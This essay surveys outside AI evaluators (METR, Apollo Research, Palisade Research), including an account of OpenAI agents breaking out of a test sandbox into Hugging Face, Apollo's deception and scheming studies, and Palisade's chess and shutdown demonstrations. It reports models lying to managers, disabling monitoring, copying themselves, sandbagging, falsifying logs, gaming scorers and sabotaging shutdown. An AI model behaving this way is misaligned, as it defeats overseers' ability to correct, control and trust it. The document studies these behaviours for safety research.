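Exit, redaction and omission all tend to make the companies look better. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is more credible because METR reached it despite these pressures, although METR staff's own worries about catastrophe could have biased their judgment against the companies. The reassuring finding, that agents could not have made such deployments robust, needs more caution because it relies partly on what the companies chose to tell METR about their safeguards.

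METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it had not published a second report by 5 December. The only assessment that covers several companies therefore describes models from nine months earlier, and METR expected the situation to change within months.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published more about Anthropic. Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models pose a particular level of danger, and METR reviews the argument. In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis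 in places.

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely.

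METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. A reader who saw only that METR and Anthropic agreed would have missed the more useful finding, that Anthropic had not shown its conclusion to be true.

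Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

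Anthropic increased METR's access in October, and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. On 5 November METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The review appeared almost four months after 15 July, and at the recent pace of progress the length of task that models can complete doubles in about that time.

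The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

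Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

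In September, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had described the drawbacks of such redactions in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just an overall judgment. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the discussion, and readers could tell whether an evaluator was incompetent or too friendly to the company. She accepted that companies need some redactions to protect their intellectual property. The November assessors had far deeper access than evaluators get in a normal test before release, but readers have to take much more of their assessment on trust.

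METR still tests individual models, though its questions now concern the company too. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The terms differed considerably from one assessment to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | Access | What the company could do |
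|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Leave silently, or redact its own non-public information |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model, for ten working days | Review and edit the summary |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact the review; Anthropic made no redactions |
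| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this |

### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and carried out about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

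METR had described this kind of case in January 2025. The agents did the damage during an internal test, and an evaluation tied to public release would not have covered the prototype.

On 28 July METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigation or at least reviewing it closely. Under the proposal, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

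METR said a full investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Investigators might also need to retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

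OpenAI allowed a narrower assessment. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on it in July and August and wrote a 91-page report. They could not query the main model involved in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Even so, the investigators corrected the public account of why the agents attacked. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool an automated scorer. People had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems on which OpenAI was testing them, but the agents had already worked out how to produce any answer. They believed that the scorer would check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, but it did not. Agents also falsified transcripts and tried to edit the logs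 of their actions, mostly without success. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

Agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The investigation did not cover what the agents did with that access, so the investigators could not rule out a rogue deployment inside OpenAI. They also had far too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

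Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious to learn that a manufacturer had limited the investigation of an airplane crash in this way. The article called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

The incident gives some support to METR's May forecast that the danger would grow. Agents had organized a large covert effort, though for test scores rather than lasting power. After the investigation, Cotra wrote that she thought frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months.

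On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a Senate homeland security subcommittee. He told the senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700, or 7% of all the agents, took part in compromising Hugging Face.

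The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers do not know how many such incidents occur, because companies may never report many of them.

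## Tests for deception: Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, testified alongside METR's Painter at the Senate hearing in September 2026. As he recounts in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he spoke about AI models that knowingly deceive people to pursue their own goals. Apollo has worked on this problem from the start.

METR's capability tests mostly depend on the model trying to succeed. A model that could deceive its testers might deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, or behave well during a test of its conduct and differently afterward. Apollo Research chose to concentrate on deception because a deceptive model could appear safe on every other test. At its launch, Apollo called deception one of the most important steps in many catastrophic scenarios, and said that detecting it in real models was the biggest and most tractable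 step toward a solution.

The better a model is at deceiving, the less testers can learn from its behavior. Apollo Research therefore planned to combine behavioral tests with interpretability, which examines the model's internal workings. In an early call for applicants, it argued that this combination gives stronger assurance than behavioral tests alone.

### What became of interpretability

Apollo kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it feared publishing would help developers build more capable models. After a year, Apollo Research (2024) reported that going without outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. The team also tried to develop a new framework and a method to go with it in about nine months. The method gave mostly negative results, and the team concluded it had moved on to large models before it understood small artificial ones well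 enough.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes a second attempt, in which Apollo aimed to split a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, into a small set of simple subnetworks that together explain what it does. The leading methods looked for patterns in a network's activity that correspond to recognizable features, but finding a feature does not show how the network computes it. Apollo's approach had shown some promise on toy models. The team had also tried using simple detectors called probes to find signs of deception inside language models. Its preliminary view was that probes could add one layer of defense but were not reliable enough on their own.

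At that point Apollo still hoped to become a center for interpretability outside the AI companies, and was looking for a large funder. It now seems to have given up this half of its agenda. The teams it described in May 2026 work on scheming, monitoring and governance, and it says in one of its job advertisements, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, that it is not hiring for interpretability. Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who led the interpretability work, is now at the company Goodfire, where his team has continued to develop ways of splitting up parameters, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*.

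Apollo was left with tests of behavior, including models' written reasoning. It still believes that models' internals matter, and has since argued that outside evaluators need deeper access to models because behavioral tests are becoming less reliable.

### The insider-trading test

Apollo's first well-known result came from a simulated stock-trading firm. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Hobbhahn published it as *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. *GPT-4 Wouldn't Lie to Me . . . Would It?* summarizes the design. The researchers told GPT-4 to manage a portfolio and put it under pressure with an email about the firm's poor results and examples of failed trades. An email from a colleague then gave it advance news of a merger. Buying the stock on that tip would be insider trading. When GPT-4 made a trade, it had to tell its manager what information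 it had used.

The researchers ran the scenario 300 times. GPT-4 bought the stock about 75% of the time, and in about 78% of those cases it did not tell the manager about the tip. When the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger, it denied this about 88% of the time. Together, these rates imply that about half of all runs ended with an illegal trade, a misleading report and a direct lie. In one run, GPT-4 reasoned beforehand that it must mention only public market data to the manager.

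The researchers also varied the prompt, and the rates changed enormously:

| Version of the prompt | Bought the stock | Hid the tip, among runs with a purchase | Hidden insider trades, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pressure | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| No email about poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| Discouraged illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No pressure | 0% | None to hide | 0% |

Discouraging GPT-4 from making illegal trades cut the number of hidden trades by more than four-fifths, although the model was more secretive in the few cases where it still traded illegally.

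Members of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce presented the demonstration at the AI Safety Summit, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. The taskforce had just taken Apollo on as a partner. The audience on 1 November 2023 included leaders from government, civil society and AI companies. Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, later cited the work in a speech, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited it in a statement for one of Schumer's Insight Forums.

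In *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), Apollo said the test showed how a model trying to be helpful might adopt strategies that people would not endorse. The demonstration worked well because officials already understood insider trading. But it was a single scenario, and the difference between 75% and zero came entirely from the wording of the prompt.

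### Supplying a goal and watching for the scheme

In 2024 Apollo tested GPT-4o for component abilities of deception, using 14 tasks that measured whether the model could reason about itself and about what others believe. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that the model was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but poor at using such reasoning when it had to act. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was probably not capable of catastrophic scheming. But these component tests were of limited use in predicting how models behaved in Apollo's later tests of scheming as a whole, as Apollo acknowledged in the title of one of its research notes.

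The later tests appeared in December 2024 in the paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Alexander Meinke, the paper's lead researcher, explained the design in a talk. To scheme, a model needs a goal and the ability to pursue it. It also has to know that its developers did not intend the goal and would stop it from pursuing the goal openly, and to conclude that it should work against them in secret. A model that already met these conditions would hide this, so researchers would struggle to observe it. Apollo therefore supplied the goal and the knowledge about the developers in the text it gave the model, and tested only whether the model would conclude that it should work against them in secret.

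In Meinke's example, the prompt tells the model to put public transport ahead of general traffic flow. While reading the data it needs, the model finds a message from its developers saying they care more about general traffic and will shut the model down if it does anything else. They also mention that they have a monitoring system. The researchers then watch whether the model disables that system.

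Apollo gave six models six tasks of this kind. In most of them it ran one version with a "nudge", an extra instruction to achieve the goal in the long term because nothing else matters, and one version without it. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways* gives the rates, which were low in most tasks and fell further without the nudge:

| What the model could do | With the nudge | Without the nudge |
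|---|---|---|
| Turn off monitoring | Claude 3 Opus tried in 5% of runs, Llama 3.1 in 3%, o1 in 2% | Claude 3 Opus and o1 in 0.3%, Llama 3.1 never |
| Avoid being replaced | Five of six models acted; Claude 3 Opus copied itself to another server in 10% of runs | Only Gemini 1.5 acted |
| Tamper with its new instructions | Claude 3 Opus rewrote them in 6% of runs | Claude 3 Opus deleted them in 0.3%; no model rewrote them |
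| Falsify a ranking of purchases | o1 invented scores in 22% of runs | o1 invented scores in 5% |

No model really escaped. TIME points out that the files the models copied were stand-ins, because Apollo did not have the real ones.

Another task compared a model's behavior when it believed it was still being evaluated with its behavior once it believed its developers had approved it for use and stopped monitoring it. In 37% to 42% of runs, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and o1 followed the developers' goal in the first setting and their own assigned goal in the second.

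The last task tested sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Models found a document saying that their developers would remove their mathematical abilities if they scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when a high score helped it and 34% when a high score would mean losing those abilities. TIME reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus also underperformed when Apollo gave them no goal.

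When the researchers questioned models about what they had done, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus usually confessed, but OpenAI's o1 usually did not. Accounts differ on how often o1 confessed. TIME reports that it did so about 20% of the time, Meinke said that it kept up the deception in more than 85% of cases, and Axios' *AI's spooky "scheming" skill* (2024) reports that it denied its actions or gave false explanations 99% of the time.

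### Contrived prompts

Apollo's critics object that these situations are artificial, because researchers choose the goal, plant the incriminating email and give the model a way to turn off monitoring. They say the results show what a model can do but not what it will do in ordinary use. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Washington think tank CSIS calls findings from such staged tests understandably jarring but easy to misread. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told TIME that results like these are often fragile and shift with small changes to the prompt. In his experience, they are often wrong by 50% but usually not by 90%.

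Apollo agreed with part of this from the beginning. When the paper came out, Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo did not claim that the scenarios were realistic or that current models could cause a catastrophe. Apollo's main reply is that the tests were meant to show whether models can scheme, and a single clear case is enough for that. Before the December results, a developer could have argued that its model was safe because it could not reason its way to a scheme. Afterward, Apollo thought developers could no longer make that argument for frontier models in general. They would have to show instead that a scheming model could not do serious harm, or that their safeguards would contain it.

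The sandbagging result without a goal is a stronger answer, because the researchers gave the model no aim to protect. Apollo regards it as the only clean measurement of a model's own tendencies in the set. Hobbhahn has also pointed to ordinary use, telling Fortune (2025) that users report models lying to them and making up evidence, and that this is strategic deception that goes beyond the usual errors.

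Apollo became more critical of its tests after running them on newer models. In *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), it reported that more capable models schemed more often on average, with large differences between tasks. But it admitted that the tests measure a mix of ability and inclination, which are hard to separate. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be better at scheming or only more willing to do it. Apollo found it hard to make clear real-world recommendations from such numbers.

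Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo tested an early version that schemed far more often than earlier models it had studied. In the most extreme run, the model forged a legal commitment, drafted a fake press release and wrote scripts to keep restoring its preferred settings, although the scripts contained mistakes and would probably have failed. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. A month later, Apollo was unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. Its testers had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or which safeguards it would add. The released version schemed about half as often as the early one in tests without a nudge to pursue its goal, but there was no significant change in tests with the nudge.

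The objection is therefore right about the percentages, and people who use them to make policy should not read them as rates of deception in daily use. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the behavior itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to cover their tracks, although nobody had set up a conflict to prompt this. However, those agents were trying to get past a scorer, while Apollo's scenarios concern models that protect a goal from their own developers.

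### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training could remove the behavior. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the study. The researchers measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI led most of the training, while Apollo led the evaluations, with limited access to the models' hidden reasoning.

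The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles and trained them to reason about these before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the models to report violations and share their reasoning with people. If a model cannot comply, it should refuse the task and explain why. The researchers wanted the models to avoid scheming because of the principles, since punishing bad behavior might only teach them to avoid getting caught.

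Different researchers then built 26 evaluations that did not resemble the training tasks, with more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

The improvement was much smaller on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. In some of these, for example, a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. OpenAI measured this reduction differently, so the two are not directly comparable, and OpenAI does not fully understand why the second was smaller.

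Covert actions may have fallen partly because the models recognized Apollo's tests. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning partway through a task. Covert actions increased when they removed passages in which a model considered that it might be in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages. The training had also made models more likely to have such thoughts. So some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may come from models that behave better when they suspect a test, and this part would not carry over to ordinary use. We can't tell from the study how large that part is.

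### When models recognize the test

Models' ability to recognize tests is a problem for all of Apollo's behavioral tests. In early 2025 Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognized when its alignment was being tested. Newer models began to check details that earlier ones had ignored. In the scenario where a model can copy itself over its successor, the successor's file was originally far too small to contain a real model, and some models noticed this and found the situation implausible. Others noticed impossible dates. Apollo corrected the file sizes and wrote software to generate believable dates, but expected models to keep finding flaws in such simple environments.

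In fewer than 1% of the transcripts from that round of tests, a model stated that it was being tested and acted on that knowledge. That figure counts only what models wrote down, and Apollo could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The problem has grown since then. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo reports strong test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and the highest rate it had ever seen in Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026.

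*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, examined how models reason about tests and oversight. Apollo has since said the evidence shows that extensive reasoning of this kind can emerge unintentionally in frontier training, and that models appear better aligned while doing it. In July 2026 it reported that when companies train models with reinforcement learning, the models become more inclined to seek whatever they believe their grader rewards. Such a model would look better on tests as it learned to guess what testers want.

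A bad result still shows that a model can scheme, but a good result has become weaker evidence. Apollo's page lists assessments of 15 model releases between August 2024 and July 2026, 12 of them from OpenAI. It also lists Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment. Many of the recent findings are reassuring comparisons with other models. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 9 July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models.

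GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the models behind the Hugging Face breach that month. The breach is consistent with Apollo's assessment, which compared one model with others and did not call any of them safe. But someone who read only that assessment would not have expected the breach. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo concluded, as METR did, that tests of a finished model come too late to catch such incidents.

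### A company with a product

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit could not meet that demand at scale. The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm and raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y.

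Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who may put its mission ahead of other considerations, with a second to be reserved once the board grows to six. These directors are supposed to be independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's official advisers since at least April 2024.

The investment pays for a team that works on Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents. One part of Watcher blocks or redirects an agent's undesirable actions as they happen, and another lets a customer's security staff examine past ones. Watcher looks for failures ranging from leaked passwords to attempts to escape oversight, so it uses Apollo's research on scheming but also deals with everyday security problems.

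Evaluations are no longer Apollo's main research priority. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo ranked them second because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Its first priority is what it calls the science of scheming, the study of whether future models will develop unintended goals by default and whether training against those goals will fail. Apollo also opened a San Francisco office and planned one in Washington to help shape policy on loss of control and on the models that companies use internally. With a commercial product and a planned policy office, Apollo is less of a single-service organization than it was in 2023.

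In Apollo Research's newest form of evaluation, the evaluators work inside the AI developer. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out how this should work. Apollo warned that such evaluations might not be very useful if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

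Apollo also narrowed its question in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). People had used "scheming" for many different things, so Apollo asked only whether models ever try to subvert the methods their developers use to align and control them or their successors. A developer should be able to show that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency toward it, that it never happened in internal use, and that the developer would detect any reasoning about it.

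Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) announced the first attempt to check these claims. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine training, evaluations and real internal use. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. This access will make the team less dependent on staged scenarios that a model might recognize. But to judge whether OpenAI would detect a scheme, the team still needs models to write down their plans.

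## Demonstrations for policymakers: Palisade Research

Palisade Research stages scenarios much like Apollo's, but designs them for officials and the public as much as for other researchers. A demonstration needs to succeed only once. Measuring how often something happens takes repeated runs and a representative sample of the situations in question. If a model cheats in 37 of 100 runs of one game, researchers have measured how often it cheats in that game with that setup. They still have only a demonstration for the broader claim that AI models break rules to reach their goals, because nobody knows how typical the game is of the work people give to models.

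Demonstrations also can't rule out misbehavior. One clear case is enough to show that a model can misbehave, as Apollo argued, but if nothing happens, the researchers may have picked the wrong scenario. Palisade accepted this limit in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*. It described most behavioral research on AI as "existence proofs", which reveal less than it would like about when and why models act as they do.

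### Why Palisade chose demonstrations

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, wanted to reach people who didn't know what AI researchers took for granted. He told Filan that Palisade's 2023 work on removing safety training from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had surprised policymakers, though few researchers would have disputed it. At the first of Schumer's Insight Forums, the technology critic Tristan Harris raised the work with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who replied that people could already find the same information online. Ladish agreed, but said he wanted to talk about future systems.

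A demonstration can easily lead to this kind of exchange because it prompts people to argue about how dangerous today's model is. Ladish planned to address this by testing successive generations of models to show officials how fast they were improving, then explaining what further abilities a system would need to take power.

He already wanted experts to agree on red lines beyond which developers would have to work differently. He also thought a government that shared his beliefs would make frontier developers operate more like a nuclear weapons project than a technology company.

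### Cheating at chess

In early 2025 Palisade told seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player or any of the models. According to Fortune (2025), the models entered their moves through a command line, which also let them tamper with the game's files. In one losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote in the scratchpad it had been given for its reasoning that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions, which made Stockfish resign.

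Time reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February. o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. None of the other five models tried without a hint from the researchers. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) explains that the hint for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was that normal play would not work.

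Palisade had several reasons to treat the percentages as approximate. o1-preview cheated less often than it had in preliminary tests, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards. Ladish complained that it is hard to do science on a subject that "can silently change without telling you". DeepSeek's service was also overloaded during the study, so R1 had less time to think.

Ladish thought the cause was reinforcement learning on difficult problems, which he said trains models to be "relentless". The chess study could not establish this, because both models that cheated unprompted were reasoning models trained in this way, but so were o1 and o3-mini, which never cheated. A year later, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) provided better evidence by testing models from all the frontier companies in a suite of environments. It found that this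 kind of training substantially increased rule-bending, as did letting a model reason for longer. In most of the environments, at least one model rarely cheated, so the tests were not simply forcing models to break the rules.

Some press coverage went far beyond the results. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* contrasted talk of consciousness with the paper's claim that reasoning models "may resort to hacking" on difficult problems. Palisade bears some responsibility for the confusion, because it gave Time the story before publishing the paper, so the first readers could not check the story against the paper. Palisade's fundraising appeal later said that "o1" had tried to win by hacking. This was probably shorthand for o1-preview, but o1 is a separate model and did not cheat in the study.

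### Resisting shutdown

Palisade's best-known demonstration followed in May 2025. A model had to solve simple math problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script and carry on. Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary* reports that three OpenAI models, Codex-mini, o3 and o4-mini, sometimes sabotaged the script although their instructions said "please allow yourself to be shut down". They did so more often when Palisade removed that line.

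Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later extended the study to 13 models. Thorstad (2026) summarizes the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

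The position of the instruction mattered as well as its wording. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, which seems to contradict Thorstad's figures. The difference is probably due to where the instructions were placed. Palisade tried them both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything, and BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* notes that models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt.

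### Self-preservation or an unclear order

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about their orders and had no drive to survive. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

| What they told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
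|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable to Palisade's figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look at the files, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The changes between conditions are more informative. If a survival drive explained the resistance, Gemini should have resisted most when it faced replacement and should also have resisted after finishing its task, but it did neither. The clearer instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

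Gemini's written reasoning supported the same interpretation. In 89% of the cases where the model failed to comply despite the advance notice, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the environment gave evidence that ambiguous orders can cause accidents, but little evidence that a model was pursuing its own agenda. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

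BlueDot published a small outside check by a participant in one of its training projects. Using Palisade's code, the participant found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs. Palisade had found 23.4% in 1,000 runs, and the confidence intervals overlap. With DeepMind's wording, resistance fell to zero. Zero in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%, which could matter for a system that people use millions of times a day.

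Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behavior to a general will to survive, and agreed that the models were largely trying to finish their task. But they had listed survival behavior among the possible explanations, and Live Science put a "survival drive" in its headline. The researchers also argued that, with enough effort, someone can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, so it proves little if the behavior disappears under one wording. By the same reasoning, a demonstration is less impressive if researchers tried hundreds of scenarios to get it. Palisade says it found the shutdown result on about its second attempt, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify this.

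People still disagree about how reassuring it is if a model resists shutdown to finish a task rather than from a lasting wish to survive. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody turns you off, so a model that works this out afresh for every task is nearly as worrying as one that permanently wants to survive. The reply was that if a goal comes from the prompt, a prompt can also limit it, and developers could tell models that obeying people comes first. DeepMind's results favor the second view for the models of 2025, at least in this environment, but they cannot show whether it will hold for models trained on much longer tasks.

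Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but denies that this is strong evidence about catastrophes, since Palisade studied one task in which nothing harmful was at stake. He adds that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That point is fair for the runs with clear instructions but less so for the first set, in which o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time. Many real users will not think to mention shutdown.

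Later experiments varied the prompts further. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no self-preserving sabotage when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses almost never use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz left that language out of their prompts and still saw Gemini 3 Flash disable a shutdown mechanism to protect another model.

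### Keeping records for the Senate

Palisade expects hostile scrutiny. Its head of research, Dmitrii Volkov, said in his 2025 talk that its work has to be "bulletproof to stand for the Senate", and he borrowed methods from the social sciences, where researchers record every step between collecting data and publishing it. An outside service logs every exchange with a model, so Palisade's staff cannot alter a transcript. They keep all the data in one repository and exclude anything else from the paper. Software then generates the charts and the paper from the repository. A reader who doubts a figure in a chart, such as 13%, can trace it to the scores that people or models gave, and then to the original transcripts.

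Volkov said this had already helped. Someone attacked one of Palisade's results in a viral Twitter thread, then retracted the claim after Palisade showed them the data. The released transcripts also let the DeepMind team reconstruct the shutdown environment before Palisade had shared its code.

These practices protect against invented or selectively quoted results. They don't address the DeepMind team's criticism of the choice of scenario, because a fully recorded test can still use a badly worded prompt.

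### Reaching an audience

Press coverage brought both 2025 studies to an audience well beyond AI researchers. Palisade lists reports in Time, the Wall Street Journal, Fox News and the BBC's Newshour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the shutdown study in the New York Times. In a House hearing, Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade by name and said that AI had sometimes put its own goals ahead of "the goals of the people that wrote the code".

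Perry's remark overstates the evidence. In both the chess and shutdown studies, the researchers' instructions set the goal, and the models pursued it in ways the researchers had not intended or had expressly forbidden. Palisade nevertheless quotes the remark in its fundraising appeal as a sign of success, without correcting it.

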